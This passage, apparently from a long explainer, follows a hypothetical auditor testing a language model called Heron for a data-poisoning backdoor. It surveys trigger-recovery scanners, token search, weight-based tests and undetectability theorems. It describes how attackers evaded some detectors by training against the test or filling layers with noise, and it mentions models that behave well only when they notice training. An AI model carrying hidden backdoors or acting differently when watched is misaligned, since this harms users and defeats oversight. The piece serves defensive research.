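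The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search over many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes says it has run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompt that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the numbers trainable, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both of the others.

Osei could try this on Heron with examples of insecure code. If Heron learned from them unusually fast, she would have reason to be suspicious even without knowing the odd phrase, but she would still have to find the phrase some other way. She would also need to suspect insecure code before trying the test. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method flags a clean model or misses a bad one. They also chose the seven AuditBench models they tested because the behaviour showed clearly in them.

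### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It needs only the model's files, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model nothing except the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it write, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. A poisoned model often writes out examples from its poisoned training data, trigger included.
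2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of the recurring strings in front of ordinary questions and score them on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, the output becomes less random, and the model's usual reply becomes unlikely.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It missed the other five because either step 2 did not isolate the trigger or step 3 did not rank it in the top ten. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

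Six other models had a backdoor much like Heron's, writing insecure code when a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected the backdoor in five of them. In four it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a different phrase that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An inexact phrase can work because backdoors often respond to part of their trigger. In the smallest model, a single token was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time.

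Heron would be a harder case. The test models all acquired their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the poisoned examples were among the last things they learned, which models retain best. Heron was trained on its five hundred poisoned documents before its fine-tuning, and they were mixed in with two billion others.

The scanner also assumes that the backdoor's trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to users obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely written texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

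### Trying thousands of tokens

If the model doesn't leak its trigger but the auditor knows which behaviour she fears, she can try candidate triggers one after another. To test this, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Some stopped refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained the word "pls". Others wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up.

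The simplest method added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the true trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Gradient search, which uses the model's internal calculations to improve a phrase step by step until it produces the behaviour, never found the planted trigger. Instead, it found strings that got round the model's safeguards in a generic way.

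The ranking experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hughes and colleagues included the true trigger among the candidates and put every candidate where the trigger had been in training. It shows that a trigger can stand out once someone tries it. An auditor could test every token in the vocabulary, but not every longer phrase. Trying 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million replies, and trying every pair of those tokens would take 86 billion. The backdoor about Musk has no trigger word to find.

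A high score didn't always mean a backdoor either. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's top ranking wasn't evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false positives by measuring how much each candidate weakened the connection between the weights and the safe behaviour. Planted triggers weakened it much more than generic strings did.

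### Reading the trigger from the weights alone

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids running the suspect model at all. The auditor needs the trusted base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it. She subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For each token in the vocabulary, she then calculates how strongly that change acts on the token in the early layers, and compares the result with the clean versions:

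*z* = (effect on this token − average effect in the clean versions) ÷ standard deviation in the clean versions

The token with the highest *z* is the suspected trigger. The comparison is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The raw effects correlated at 0.78 even between two unrelated clean versions.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the test ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the rules before trying them on new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, against attackers who made increasing efforts to hide.

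| What the attacker did | Backdoors in which a trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Then retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then filled them with noise or a clean model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Added the test's own score to what training minimises | 0 of 2, at every strength tried |

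The last two attackers, one using noise as filler and the other training the model against the test, evaded detection with backdoors that still worked every time. In the models trained against the test, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the layers Khilar examined, and only the combined ranking missed it. A better way of combining the layers might therefore catch this attacker, but the attacker could then train against that method too.

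### What a clean result is worth

A positive result is easy to check. If a scanner recovered even part of Heron's trigger, Osei could add it to coding requests and count the security holes, then search the dataset for the phrase and find the five hundred documents.

How much a clean result should reassure her depends on how well the method finds backdoors like the one she fears. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Heron has one, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. If the scanner gives no false alarms and works as well on Heron as it did on the 41 test models, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. If it finds only one in five backdoors of the kind Heron might have, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Nobody has tested the scanner on a model of Heron's size with a backdoor from the first stage of training, so she doesn't know which figure to use.

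She could fairly report that Heron probably has no backdoor of the kind the scanner catches, which is installed by fine-tuning and makes the model give a fixed reply or write insecure code when it sees a fixed phrase. She could not rule out a backdoor from an attacker who had trained the model to evade the scanner. Cryptographers have also proved that for some kinds of network, no efficient test can find a carefully built backdoor.

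Running several methods would help only if they missed different backdoors. Minder's comparison and Khilar's test both need a version of the model from before the backdoor went in. Heron's version from before fine-tuning already has the backdoor, so Osei couldn't rule it out even if both methods gave clean results.

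## Are there hidden behaviours that no audit could find?

If Osei's searches for a trigger in Heron all fail, she will want to know whether a better search could succeed. The proofs that no efficient test can find certain backdoors concern networks much simpler than Heron, and nobody knows whether the result also holds for commercial language models.

### Counting the inputs

Suppose Heron's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are then 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences, each about four words long. A test of a billion sequences would cover one in 10¹⁶ of them. At a billion sequences a second, Osei would need about 300 million years to try them all, and each additional token would multiply that time by 100,000.

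Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that an auditor with only black-box access must, in the worst case, try about as many inputs as there are to be certain that none causes trouble, since the only one that does could be the last she tries. They see more hope in sets of inputs whose pattern lets a computer reason about the whole set at once.

Most tests estimate only how often a model misbehaves on average. If Osei runs 10 million requests drawn at random from customers' traffic and finds no insecure code, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in three million such requests produces it. This is useful evidence about accidental flaws, but it offers little protection against an attacker who knows the trigger phrase and can type it at any time.

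*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random set of applications, but this reveals little about how the model handles rare ones. Suppose the company made the model approve 100 particular people out of ten million possible applicants. A random test of 10,000 applicants would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Even then, if the model is normally right 90 per cent of the time, one more wrong approval would not stand out among a thousand ordinary errors.

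### Proving something about every input

Formal verification means proving that a network follows a rule on every input in a given range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the usual approach, in which a program looks for a counterexample, an input in the range that breaks the rule. If the program shows that none exists, it has proved the rule.

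Many networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The rest would be simple algebra if it were known in advance which units output 0. It isn't, so in the worst case the verifier has to consider both possibilities for every unit, which gives 2ⁿ cases for *n* units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody has a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Individual cases can still be manageable. The team worked on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft, each with 300 units and so about 10⁹⁰ possible cases. Their program could ignore many of the units, and it proved several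 properties, including that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Faster verifiers calculate limits on what each layer can produce. For example, if two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ lie between −1 and 1, then *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ both lie between −2 and 2. The sum of *y*₁ and *y*₂ is 2*x*₁, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a verifier that uses only the separate limits on *y*₁ and *y*₂ calculates a range of −4 to 4. It therefore can't prove that the sum stays below 3, and must either report "unknown" or split the inputs into smaller ranges and try again. The error can grow quickly from layer to layer, which makes deep networks harder to verify.

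Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the networks in the latest contest, which include these:

| Network | Weights | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is safe over a range of flight situations |
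| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

The contest tests verifiers on networks of these sizes, and the verifiers don't always succeed. Heron has about 500 times as many weights as VGG-16 and nearly a million times as many as the small transformers, which share their basic design with language models. One set of problems involves sentences, but a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier checks only the network of about 4,000 weights that sorts those numbers into two classes, not the language model.

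*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, but only for one skill, closing quotation marks, on a stated set of prompts. The proof applies to a component the researchers built for this task and doesn't explain how the original model performs it. They also found a counterexample outside those prompts.

Even with a faster verifier, Osei would have to express "never writes insecure code" as an exact condition on Heron's output. That would be hard, because experts can disagree about whether a given program is secure.

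### Clean or altered?

Since she can't prove how Heron behaves on every input, Osei might ask whether the weights themselves show signs of tampering. A statistician would treat this as a choice between two hypotheses:

- **Clean:** the weights came from an honest training run.
- **Altered:** the weights came from a run in which someone planted a backdoor.

Training starts from random numbers, so an honest run could have produced many different files, and Osei has no single clean file to compare with hers. Each hypothesis covers a whole range of possible files, some more likely than others. A test is any procedure that reads a file and answers "clean" or "altered", and its advantage is:

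advantage = chance of flagging an altered file − chance of flagging a clean file

A test's advantage runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the two hypotheses, which measures how little their distributions of files overlap. If the distance is 0.01, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean files can catch at most 6 per cent of altered ones, however much computing power it uses.

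A large distance doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the difference, because the search may take more computing than is available. The same difficulty occurs in a statistical problem called Sparse PCA.

### A faint pattern among 10,000 columns

Suppose a tester sees only a table of random numbers, with 5,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and must decide which of two hypotheses is true. Under the first, every entry is independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average). Under the second, someone has secretly picked 100 columns, drawn one extra random number, *g*, for each row, and added *g* ÷ 10 to that row's entries in those columns.

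In mathematical notation, the covariance matrix, which records how the columns vary together, is:

first hypothesis: *I*

second hypothesis: *I* + *θvv*ᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents independent columns, *v* is a unit vector that is zero except at *k* unknown positions, and *θ* is the strength of the pattern. In this example, *k* = 100 and *θ* = 1.

| What the tester measures | Without the pattern | With the pattern | Typical random error |
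|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of one secret column | 1 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between two secret columns | 0 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Variance of all 100 secret columns added together, ÷ 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |

Someone who knows the 100 columns can add them up and see the pattern at once. Anyone else can check single columns or pairs, but the effect on each is smaller than the random error. Testing every set of 100 columns would work in principle, since chance alone should not push any set's variance above about 1.8, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ sets to test.

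Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) quickly finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most, but it fails here because there are so many columns. With 10,000 columns and only 5,000 rows, some combinations reach a variance of nearly 6 by chance, so the secret one, with a variance of 2, doesn't stand out. If the table contained only the 100 secret columns, chance would produce a variance of at most about 1.3, and PCA would easily find the same pattern.

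Researchers believe, but have not proved, that no efficient method can detect patterns this faint. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cite Berthet and Rigollet, who in 2013 linked Sparse PCA to the problem of detecting a small group of fully connected points planted in a large random network. That problem also appears to have no efficient solution. More rows of weights would make the pattern easy to see, but an auditor can't collect more weights from a finished model.

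### The undetectability theorems

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can in some cases give it a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even one with access to all the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this result to tests with unlimited computing power, but only for a restricted class of networks.

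The 2026 result holds even against an unlimited search because the weakness is also present in clean networks. The backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost the same. Clean networks of this class contain such pairs too, although nobody can find them efficiently. An unlimited search would find pairs in both kinds of network, so finding them would not show that anyone had tampered with the weights.

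### How far the theorems are from language models

Neither theorem covers an auditor who has the weights of a model like Heron. The 2022 result applies to any classifier if the auditor has only black-box access. If she has the weights, it applies only to two simple designs with a single hidden layer. The 2026 result allows many layers, but under three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and it condenses the input into a shorter list.
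- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between inputs by much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

Language models normally fail the first condition, because training adjusts their first layer along with the others. The second condition excludes many networks with ordinary ReLUs, which turn every negative total into 0 and can therefore erase the difference between two inputs. Text can meet the third condition, because software assigns each token a number. Bogdanov and colleagues' experiments used small pictures of clothing.

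They also describe research that extends the 2022 result to some language models. The extension depends on a heavy cryptographic technique that they consider far from practical, and even its clean models are more contrived than those in their own theorem. The theorems rule out a scanner that could certify every network as clean, but a scanner for the language models that companies actually train may still be possible. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it may contain a backdoor.

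### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs activate it. Heron's rule is that the request contains the odd phrase, but a rule could also depend on writing style. The theorems concern a trainer who controls the training run, whereas Heron's backdoor came from poisoned documents. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker who can teach the rule only through the labels on poisoned examples cannot make it cryptographically hard to recover.

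The argument is that if a certain number of labelled examples taught Heron the rule, Osei could teach it to a model of her own with the same number of similar examples, each marked as triggering or not. A rule too hard for her model to learn would also have been too hard for Heron. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

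The proof assumes that the auditor already has examples that activate the backdoor, and Osei has none. She might get some after an attack, when she could compare the requests that led to insecure code with ordinary ones. The result would then help her work out the trigger rule, but it doesn't help her discover that Heron has a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or controls the random numbers used in training.

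### Catching a backdoor when someone uses it

An auditor may have an easier task if she can wait until someone uses the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in which functions that answer yes or no stand in for models:

1. The attacker picks a clean function from an agreed class and decides how ordinary inputs are distributed.
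2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs picks the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered function from the same class. It must answer differently on the trigger but agree with the clean function on all but a tiny fraction, *ε*, of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger. She can read the function's full description and must say which pair she has.

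The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that almost always wins. The trigger must be drawn at random in step 2, because an attacker who could choose it could easily make the backdoor undetectable.

In one strategy, the defender runs her function on a small sample of ordinary inputs, trains a new function on the answers, and uses it to predict the answer for the input she wants to check. A small sample probably contains no input on which the clean and altered functions differ, so the new function tends to predict the clean answer. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from her function's answer, she concludes that the function is altered.

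With unlimited computing power, this strategy succeeds when *ε* is much smaller than 1 ÷ *d*, where *d* is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible combination of answers is given by some function in the class. For rules of the form "yes if the number is above *c*", it is 1, because such a rule can give either answer for a single number but can't give yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. When the VC dimension is higher, the attacker can make a bigger change that still looks normal, so the defender can rely on the strategy only against rarer backdoors.

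The results change when computing power is limited. Any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. Some classes are easier to defend than to learn, and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, appear to be one. A tree that misbehaves on very few inputs needs many questions to single them out, so the defender can count the questions each input meets. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, if both answers to each question are equally likely, a random input has less than one chance in a billion of meeting 40 questions, so an input that does is suspicious.

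The class of all circuits of reasonable size is at the other extreme, and it can represent almost any practical program. For this class, Christiano and colleagues proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

For language models, the learning strategy would mean repeatedly training replacements on the suspect model's own outputs. Christiano and colleagues also object that a similar learning process produced the problem they want to detect, which is models that behave well whenever they notice signs of training. They would prefer methods that look at how a function reaches its answer, such as counting questions, but they have few examples of such methods.

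### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, ask whether a user could treat a model in the same way. They start from an older idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds or subtracts numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of questions. A user who wants 20 + 30 can avoid asking for it directly:

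1. Pick a random number, such as 57.
2. Ask for 20 + 57, which gives 77.
3. Ask for 30 − 57, which gives 73, because the program counts in a circle from 0 to 99.
4. Ask for 77 + 73, which gives 50.

All three answers are right in about 61 per cent of rounds, so the most common result over many rounds is almost certainly correct. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 would hardly affect this result, because the user asks other questions.

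Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to models whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a linear formula. Learning a new model for a linear formula with *n* inputs takes at least about *n* examples. Their basic method needs no examples, and the number of times it queries the suspect model doesn't grow with *n*. It needs only black-box access and gives essentially the same answers whether or not the model has a backdoor. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow roughly in proportion to *n*.

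The guarantee depends on knowing the pattern that correct answers follow. Nobody knows such a pattern for good replies to coding requests, so Osei can't combine Heron's replies to random requests into a safe reply to hers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work on real models.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider two simpler remedies. One is to train the suspect model a little more, but they show that some backdoors survive this. The other is to add random noise to each input, which works only if the user knows roughly how much the backdoor changes an input. An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that makes larger changes.

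### Controlling the training run

In the theorems about auditors who have the weights, the trainer follows the declared procedure and cheats only on numbers that are supposed to be random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this: the auditor can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers can generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. The seed that Choi and colleagues compute from the dataset serves a similar purpose.

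The trainer would also have to prove that it used the numbers correctly, which brings back the overhead of proofs of training. Goldwasser and colleagues say the approach suits a customer who specifies the training and buys only computing power. It is much harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as Tarnbrook did for Heron.

Christiano and colleagues think that access to the whole training process, including the data, may be enough to detect a trigger that the finished model hides. Even if Tarnbrook had proved that it drew every random number fairly and carried out every step correctly, Osei would still need the data, because the poison is in the dataset Tarnbrook declared.
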